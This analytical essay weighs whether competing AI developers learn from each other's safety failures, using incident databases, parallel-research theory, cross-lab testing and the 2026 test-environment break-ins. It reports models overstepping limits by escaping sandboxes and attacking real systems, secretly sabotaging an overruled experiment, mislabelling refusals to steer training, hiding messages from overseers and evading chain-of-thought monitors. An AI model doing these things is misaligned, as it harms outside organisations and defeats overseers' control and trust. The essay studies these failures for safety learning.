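Nobody seems to have good figures on how often developers, outsiders or victims are the first to notice a failure. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly show who made a failure public rather than who noticed it first. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three of these databases. Every one came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator, a platform or some other third party, and none included a child's own account. Slow harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot,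 seldom produce an event that anyone would report.

Companies rarely report their own incidents in filings with the US securities regulator, the one place where researchers have checked systematically. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to company filings. The company itself had reported the incident in 33 of those cases, or 1.7%. This is weak evidence about who discovered the failures, because a company can find one and tell customers, or nobody, without mentioning it to investors. The study also left out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

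*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists, in order, the filters a failure must pass through to reach a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, and a record must survive. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Biases at each filter multiply. A chatbot failure that shocks an American user and goes viral will probably be recorded, but a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be.

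The collection methods also distort the data. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it held 1,460 incidents, mostly from volunteers who had happened to read a news article. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor with 9,218 incidents. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and may record one event several times if the stories appear more than four days apart.

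In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, the OECD monitor returned 77 matches in the United States for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. From published usage figures, they estimated that chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million American conversations that year. The two numbers measure different things, because the monitor mostly captures cases that end in physical harm, but almost none of the failures in those conversations could have reached it.

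A rising count of bad conversations need not mean that systems are getting worse. In the same estimates, bad conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

These estimates depended heavily on data from OpenAI, which had published how often its users showed signs of suicidal planning and how well its models responded. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini. Having several developers in principle gave the researchers more failures to study, but they had detailed data from only one.

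Other researchers have found problems with comparing failure counts over time and between companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), people report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, and routine incidents may go unreported as the technology becomes familiar. Companies' own figures also depend on how much they spend on detection, so a developer that looks harder for failures can appear to have more of them.

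Incident databases are especially likely to miss technical failures that hurt nobody, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out, and these include near misses. Reports can also take months to reach a database, and the entries seldom explain much. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that databases usually lack sensitive records, such as an agent's chain of thought, which investigators may need to work out why the agent failed.

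Incident counts are a poor way to compare a field of many developers with a single leader. One faulty test at a shared supplier can produce separate entries for several developers. Allmendinger and colleagues also caution that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so even the most instructive failure of the year might go unrecorded if it happened at a small developer with an unusual model.

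## Whether competing developers try different things

Developers can also learn by trying different ways of preventing failures and comparing the results. How much they learn depends on how different the methods are and whether anyone can tell which worked better.

### The best of several attempts

The theory comes from weapons research. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson published an example in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft and has several promising designs. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the numbers. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force finishes the best design it has found, the averages are as follows.

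| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the risk of ending up with a poor design falls from 60% to 36%. A third adds a little to the cost but saves four months. Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, which made three the best number.

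Scherer objects that Nelson considered only simultaneous attempts. The air force could also wait to start a second prototype until the first had fallen short. This strategy costs the least and takes the longest (last row of the table).

A single AI leader could try safety methods in series, because it can set its own pace. It could train a model with one method, study it for a year and use the findings to choose the next. Scherer notes that working in series becomes more attractive when each attempt yields useful information for the next. Competing developers rarely have a year to spare, so they try different methods in parallel. But if they are short of time mainly because they are racing, parallel work is partly a remedy for a problem that competition created.

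*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel projects make most sense when the hoped-for advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI safety meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful because a full test of a training method may require a full-sized model, though developers can try many methods on small ones first. A summary of the paper adds that early work should be able to remove much of the uncertainty. That may be difficult in AI safety, because a method that works on a weak model may still fail on a strong one.

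Nelson's designs are either good or poor. Suppose instead that the quality of safety methods follows a normal distribution. One developer can expect a method of average quality. The best of two methods is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than that, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. Going from one developer to two therefore improves the best method more than going from five to ten.

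These figures assume that the developers' methods are unrelated. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means equally good or bad in every case. The quality of each method then has a part that all developers share and a part of its own:

quality = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part

The shared part is the same for every developer, so picking the best method cannot improve it. The gain from having several developers therefore shrinks to √(1 − r) of what it would be if nothing were shared.

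| Developers | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain, so that five developers do about as well as two unrelated ones would.

The gain also depends on recognising the best method. If developers judge unrelated methods by a test whose scores correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, the gain halves again, because they will often pick a method that scored well by luck. This is a serious problem for alignment, since a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

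Variety also makes the worst method worse. The worst of five unrelated methods is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. That doesn't matter much when choosing a fighter, because the air force never flies the rejected designs in combat. But people use models from developers with poor safety methods, at least until those developers switch to better ones.

### Sharing lessons and keeping variety

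Developers can benefit from a rival's better method only if they hear about it. But if they share everything immediately, they may all settle on the same method too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model devised by two economists to show how this could happen.

Ten hypothetical doctors can prescribe an old drug that cures half of their patients or a new drug that is either slightly better or slightly worse. They start with different opinions about which drug is better. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. The doctors already know how well the old drug works, so they learn something only when somebody prescribes the new one.

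Suppose the new drug is better, but one doctor's patients have a run of bad luck. If all ten doctors see her results, they may all go back to the old drug, and then nobody produces the evidence that could correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each talks to only two others, most never see her results and continue to test the new drug. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to be right.

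*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage disappears when the problem is easier. Zollman's new drug had a success rate of 50.1%, barely higher than the old one's. At 51%, the ring's advantage in reaching the right answer fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it was gone. The advantage also faded when there were more doctors or when each doctor treated more patients per round.

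The ring could also be extremely slow. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring always reached the right answer, and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time. But the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

AI safety looks like one of the hard cases where the Zollman effect could plausibly occur. There are few frontier developers, serious failures are fairly rare, and it is difficult to measure whether one alignment method is slightly better than another. But learning a hundred times more slowly would hardly be practical in a field that replaces its models every few weeks. Rosenstock and colleagues also warn that nobody knows which real research communities resemble these theoretical models. Philosophers often cite early research on stomach ulcers as a real example of the effect, but others dispute that free communication caused the mistake.

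There are better ways than secrecy to preserve variety. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some researchers keep studying an unpopular option, and setting standards for how much evidence people need before they drop one. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they believe is worse. When they do this often enough, groups that share everything do better than groups that don't.

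Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a kind of public good because the explorer bears the burden of trying something that will probably be worse, while everyone benefits from the result. People left to themselves therefore explore too little. An AI company has the same reason to use a method that already works and let a rival test an unfamiliar one. Having more companies doesn't remove this reason, and they may all crowd into the same line of research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is useful because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms duplicate each other's research more than is good for society.

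Companies can also be too stubborn. Zollman's 2010 follow-up, excerpted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, found that limiting information or giving people extreme initial opinions preserves variety, but that doing both makes disagreement last too long. AI companies could easily end up in this position because they keep secrets from each other and each is committed to its own approach.

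Developers can share lessons about failures without losing much variety in their methods. If one developer reports that its agent deleted records, its rivals have a reason to look for the same fault, but they can fix it in different ways. Variety falls when developers abandon a method after one bad result, or copy the leader's method before anyone has tested the alternatives.

### How alike the developers are

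The leading developers have much in common. Nearly all their language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The developers rent or buy chips from a handful of suppliers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between the companies. By the time of the break-ins of 2026, several developers had used the same outside testing company.

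*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best large measurement of how similar competing developers' models are. It reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. One set of results covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions.

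In the smaller set of models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In the larger set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In both sets, agreement was between a third and two-fifths of the way from the random rate to 100%.

Which company built a model made little difference to how closely it matched others. In the set of 71, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. This weakens the argument that many developers learn more, because frontier developers have the most accurate models.

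Kim and colleagues also tested the practical effect of this similarity. They had 20 language models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted various jobs, and then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers made unrelated choices, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, more than 60 times the share predicted by the formula for independent failures.

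Shared errors also weaken one model's ability to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade less accurate models, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. A developer that uses its own AI to inspect a rival's could miss faults for the same reason.

It is unclear how far these results apply to safety. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and an error in the answer key would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Most importantly, exam mistakes differ from deleting records or deceiving a user. If safety methods had a correlation of 0.4, which is only a guess from the exam results, developers would keep about three-quarters of the gain from variety.

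Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's, which it calls a constitution and uses to train Claude, relies more on explaining the reasons for good conduct, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules about whose instructions take priority. But the two documents often lead to the same answer. In a test where an agent discovers that its user is committing fraud, both imply that the agent should refuse to help and should not report the user on its own initiative. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

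Developers differ more in how much care they take than in the methods they use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade companies' safety practices, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with external testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. These differences are less useful for learning about safety than differences in method. A company that does little testing will probably have different failures from a careful one, but it is also less likely to notice and explain them.

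Competition can also make companies more alike. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but had reversed those policies by 2026. Their rivals xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships. This was a change in business policy, not in alignment methods, but the same competitive pressure could make companies drop a safety method that customers dislike.

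### What developers have learned by testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025), which called this the first exercise of its kind, compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models.

The models differed most clearly in how they handled questions they could not answer reliably. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Each company could have measured its own models alone, but the comparison showed that another developer had made a different trade-off and roughly how large its downside was.

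In the same exercise, OpenAI concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to be the safest. That was mostly true of its own models. But Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off when OpenAI tested for scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge. The Claude models also did better without reasoning in one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Someone who had studied only OpenAI's models could easily have concluded that more reasoning makes models safer in general.

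Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but it saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with harmful acts (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

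OpenAI's account of what it learned is fairly modest. It was already working on most of the weaknesses that Anthropic found. It gained more from the unfamiliar tests, which covered subjects that its own tests had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. A single leader could get some of this benefit by hiring outsiders to write tests, but the outsiders would have no comparable model to try them on.

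The scores are hard to compare. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had designed to break particular OpenAI models, so Claude may have done well partly because nobody had looked for its weak points. In another, Claude models seemed worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the automatic grader's mistakes.

The cooperation was also fragile. Anthropic soon withdrew the special access after a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, an extract from the Techzine article.

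In a broader comparison in 2026, Lynch and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the same simulated situations on models from six developers. In one situation, managers at an AI company had overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other 11 models did anything similar, and only once. But models from all six developers sometimes interfered without permission and told the team about it.

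These results resemble the split between common and separate causes in the beta-factor model. Open interference appeared in every developer's models, so one developer could have discovered it alone. Secret sabotage occurred mostly in one Google model, and without Google it might not have been found until later.

Anthropic's own models stood out in another test, in which they had to label whether a second model had followed its instructions. The second model had refused to help with, for example, mass surveillance, so the right label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, five Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers.

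This matters because developers use AI models to grade training data and to monitor other models. The comparison showed that the prompt's wording was not enough to cause the problem in every capable model. However, the strongest evidence about the cause came from an experiment on Claude models, which Anthropic could have run without any rivals. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the warning so that the other label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

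Models from one company can also differ as much as models from different companies. In a test where the user wanted to hide a suspicious payment, Gemini 3 Flash altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, and DeepSeek V4 did in every run.

Lynch and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the developers. They refined each situation by trying it on particular models, and might have found other weaknesses if they had started with different models. The labelling test used only refusals by a Claude model, on subjects where Claude models tend to refuse.

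All of these tests examined models from the outside. In February 2026, the evaluation group METR began a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. An outside group can compare internal systems that rivals would not show each other.

### Rival teams inside one project

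A single project can also try several things at once. In 1942 the American atomic bomb programme backed five ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer reports that it took four of them into production. Experts changed their rankings of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the current favourite would have been risky. The programme also developed two bomb designs and used both.

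An AI project could do the same by giving several teams their own computing power and telling them to train different models. A commenter on Forethought's note liked AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would develop several AGIs in coordination. Such a project might get more variety than a market would, because it could assign a team to an approach that no company would pay for. The teams could also see each other's failures in full, without worrying about trade secrets.

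But the teams would probably share managers, security rules and testers. If they also fine-tuned the same pre-trained model, r would be high however hard they competed. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and thinks fewer projects could reduce innovation. It also notes that teams inside one project might still race each other, which is one of the main drawbacks of competition.

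The biggest difference is that leaders who lose faith in an approach can close a team within their own project, but they can't close a rival company that has its own investors. The bomb programme considered centrifuges one of the best methods in December 1941, but found them too difficult and cancelled the planned factory in November 1942. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries. The decision was probably reasonable, since the programme was in a hurry and other methods worked, but it shows that a project can drop a good idea because it isn't ready yet.

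Commenters on Forethought's note argued about whether this had happened on a larger scale in fusion research, which aims to generate power by joining atomic nuclei. One commenter said that teams on many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until the field centralised and progress became very slow. Another replied that fusion couldn't advance until magnets, electronics and manufacturing improved. On this view, the field probably centralised because fusion was hard, rather than centralisation making fusion harder.

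The first commenter answered that one group of researchers had pushed for centralisation. They wanted to build ever larger tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot gas in place with magnets, and they won most of the government funding for about half a century. New materials then made the same plan cheap enough for private companies. The commenter believed that nobody had discovered far better designs, which would not need to be so large, because the money went to tokamaks.

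Nobody can confirm this without finding such a design. Better magnets explain why tokamaks became cheaper, but not what other machines might have achieved with the same funding. Governments also did not abandon every alternative. In 2022, an American government laboratory that uses lasers instead of a tokamak became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than the lasers had delivered to the target holding the fuel. The US nuclear weapons programme had paid for the lasers, so they did not have to compete with tokamaks for the same money.

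Fusion research also had many laboratories in several countries throughout this period. If the first commenter is right, the laboratories lost variety because they depended on funders who favoured one design. AI companies could lose it in the same way if investors would fund only one method of building and training models.

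## How one company's disclosure of an AI break-in led others to look

The AI break-ins of 2026 are the best test so far of the claim that developers learn from each other's failures. Models from four developers got into other organisations' computers during hacking tests, in some cases months before anyone realised. All four companies found out in the second half of July, three of them only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in.

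### From Hugging Face to Anthropic

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company had contained the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had reduced some of their usual safeguards and was testing how well they could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got online and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

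Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's security alert went off on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion a day later. By then Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about its part for long.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), an internal team saw in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and using internet access they should not have had. But the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant the team's findings were. Their staff repaired the damage and resumed the tests. The agents were back online by 8 July and got into Hugging Face on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed or failed to act on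 several warning signs.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they did not run on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

This weakens one argument for a single leader, which is that teams within one project can see each other's failures in full. Although they can, this warning did not get from one part of OpenAI to another for about six weeks, while a rival took two days to act on OpenAI's public announcement.

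That rival, Anthropic, began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, when it found records suggesting that Claude had reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told the affected organisations and Irregular, which had built the test environments. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

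OpenAI's first statement gave few details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more, and the full technical report took another month. For example, the first statement did not mention that the agents had been exchanging messages, so nobody outside OpenAI knew to look for such exchanges. But Anthropic learned enough from it to know that models could reach the internet from tests that should have been sealed, and to search for such cases.

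The quick search missed the January incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September after a wider search of about 481 million records. The learning lag for that incident was therefore more than seven months. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had released several newer models in the meantime. Anthropic had not yet studied it as closely as the others, partly because the model was old and had been trained quite differently.

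### How the others found out

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Irregular says it disabled the test and went through its logs after working on the problem with a customer, which the dates suggest was Anthropic. If so, OpenAI's admission about one failure led within eight days to news of another OpenAI failure, through a rival and a shared supplier.

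Meta followed on 5 August, saying in a statement carried by CTV News that a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, much as other developers' models had. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta probably learned of the incident from Irregular, which says it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

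Google took longest to tell the public. On 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and that Irregular had since changed its testing (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Google had by then known for about seven weeks. As far as outsiders can tell, Google discovered the break-ins because Irregular notified it, and disclosed them because of the newspaper's report.

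Irregular's own account added to the confusion. In the account, published on 14 August according to CyberScoop, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers. But Google did not comment for another five weeks, so anyone counting the affected developers in August would have found only three.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident independently. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test on AISI's own simulated networks, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressed a volunteer to approve it, but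 the volunteer refused.

AISI's staff were alert but had not benefited from the earlier warnings. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, Anthropic also knew that its Mythos 5 model had attacked real systems during a test, but it did not publish this until 30 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions at AISI. Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, but AISI does not mention this in its account. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

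Publication came six days after discovery, which is fast by most companies' standards but was still too late for the next test of the same model.

The table lists the incidents in the order in which they became public.

| Whose models | Test environment | Who noticed first | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | Irregular | Anthropic | 30 July |
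| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular | 4 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Probably Irregular | 5 August |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | Irregular | Anthropic | 9 September |
| Google | Irregular | Probably Irregular | 18 September |

More cases came out in the autumn. By 10 October, ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) included a false tip about an unsolved murder that a Claude model had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July, and attempts to hack a Canadian government site in May and June. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found the hacking attempts and thought they resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to the company. Transluce is not a frontier developer, so its discovery is an example of wider scrutiny rather than of competition among developers.

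### What a second developer added

These events support the argument for many developers in one important respect. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, and the company did not look for break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Nobody can know when it would otherwise have looked, but it had already gone about six months without looking.

A single leader would also have had the Hugging Face break-in to learn from, and a careful company would then have checked its other tests. OpenAI did start a wider review, and by 28 July it had found a few more cases in which its models had used other people's accounts on outside services. But Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in that happened during Irregular's tests, and Irregular seems to have started looking because Anthropic did. A second developer therefore indirectly brought OpenAI news of a failure that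 its own review had apparently not yet reached.

The third and fourth developers added much less. By the time Meta and Google disclosed their incidents, Irregular had already disabled the faulty test. Their disclosures usefully confirmed that other companies' models could do the same thing, but revealed no new fault in the test. The simple formulas predict roughly this result when failures have a common cause that somebody has already noticed.

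Hugging Face made the original discovery because it had a security team capable of catching an AI agent in its systems, not because there were more AI developers. It then published what it found. The two victims that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI's agents had targeted a small business instead, the discovery and the searches that followed might have come later.

### One supplier

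All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built. Journalists soon reported the same about the other developers' incidents. A typical headline from August was *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026). However, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had happened during its internal testing.

Both accounts are right, because OpenAI had two incidents. Irregular ran the test that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August but had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI said at the time that the two were separate. Readers understandably confused them. When CTV News reported Meta's disclosure on 5 August, it mentioned Hugging Face as OpenAI's example and Irregular as the cause of Meta's incident. CyberScoop dated OpenAI's incident with Irregular to 29 July, which was actually the day OpenAI heard about it.

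Irregular traces every disclosure after 30 July to a single test scenario. That explanation fits the cases in which a made-up company had the same name as a real one, including OpenAI's and Google's, but not all of Anthropic's. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. One was the PyPI upload, and in another Claude searched thousands of systems until it found one it could enter. All three involved an internet connection that Anthropic thought was closed.

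Five of the seven incidents in the table share a cause, and the coincidence of names explains only some of those five. The other two, at OpenAI and AISI, came from separate set-ups. Constantin is right to object to treating the incidents as four companies independently losing control of their models, but one supplier's mistake doesn't explain all of them.

Sharing a supplier had one advantage. Irregular had the test records of several developers, so it could tell them all within days what had happened. If each developer had used a different testing company, they would probably have had fewer failures in common, but nobody would have had the records needed to alert them all.

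The failure that set off the search also did not involve Irregular. Before July, repeated break-ins at four of Irregular's customers had not led any of them to the problem. A different kind of failure, at a company running its own test, led to its discovery. Two developers with separate testing arrangements may therefore produce more safety learning than four that share one.

### Anthropic's two diagnoses

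In July, Anthropic mostly took its models' written reasoning at face value. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude kept describing the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising that its target was real, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

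By September, the company had tested the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought everything was a simulation. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the incident records after changing the evidence they saw. If the explanation were right, stronger signs that the situation was real should have made Mythos 5 hold back. These signs made it more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but they hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

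The researchers also showed Mythos 5 single pieces of that evidence without the rest of the run, and it judged them to be real much more often than it had during the attack. When they asked follow-up questions, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Anthropic concluded that its models had two faults. They interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing (biased reasoning), and they continued with tasks even when this could cause harm (recklessness). Anthropic had seen milder forms of both, but its pre-release tests had not shown that they could be this severe.

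The faults were worse in some models than in others. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident, but they would have been a weaker safeguard against Mythos 5, which carried on despite fairly strong evidence that it was doing harm.

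The reassuring observation that the newest model stopped its attack did not hold up well either. When researchers re-ran the attack, the model usually kept going, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The same caution applies to Google's incidents. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it detected that it was inside real companies, but this is the same kind of evidence that Anthropic had in July.

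Anthropic's description of the damage also changed. In July, it said Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In September, Anthropic still accepted parts of the first diagnosis. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had noted that both companies' models seemed to be trying to finish their tests, with no sign of independent goals. Anthropic still believed this, at least about its own models. It also still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly cut off from the internet. The models' behaviour made the consequences of that operational failure worse.

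The second diagnosis is incomplete. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate may be a poor guide to how the newer models would behave on the real internet, because they always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

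### What a hasty lesson would have taught

A developer that relied on the July diagnosis would have checked its suppliers' network settings and rewritten its test instructions, which were both worth doing. But it would have had no particular reason to change how it trained its models, and it might have expected the next release to behave better because Anthropic's newest model had stopped.

A rival that copied Anthropic's diagnosis might also have trusted chains of thought too much. Anthropic later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident also relied too heavily on chains of thought, so a rival that copied both would have had two safeguards with the same weakness.

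Anthropic's July diagnosis spread without its qualifications. The company had written that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the line between the two was not sharp. ComplexDiscovery's August summary called them an operational failure rather than an alignment failure. OpenAI explained its own incident with Irregular in much the same way, saying that a model had mistaken a real website for part of the simulation. Irregular wrote that its incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour. On 19 September, ten days after Anthropic had changed its mind, Constantin was still arguing that a model that attacks aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what the exercise requires.

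Evidence against this view had been public since 4 August. The internet connection in AISI's test was deliberate, so a mistaken setting could not explain why Mythos 5 targeted real people. Four more break-ins at Irregular would not have helped to separate the fault in the test from the fault in the model, because both were present every time. AISI's test did help, because its set-up was different. AISI is a government institute, so a single leading developer could also have had this kind of test if it had given the institute access.

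AISI's evidence also has weaknesses. The institute could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it had not told them what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules.

The test also allowed a comparison between rivals' models. AISI reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the trouble came from one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI says its model also reused something another company's agent had left behind. This makes it harder to count independent failures, since one developer's model can now help cause a failure in another's.

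Anthropic acknowledged that it had traded accuracy for speed, limiting its first analysis so it could disclose the incidents promptly. The urgent information was that tests at Irregular had an open internet connection, and Anthropic told Irregular this three days before it published anything. It could therefore have disclosed the incidents promptly and explained why the models had behaved as they did later, or left that question open.

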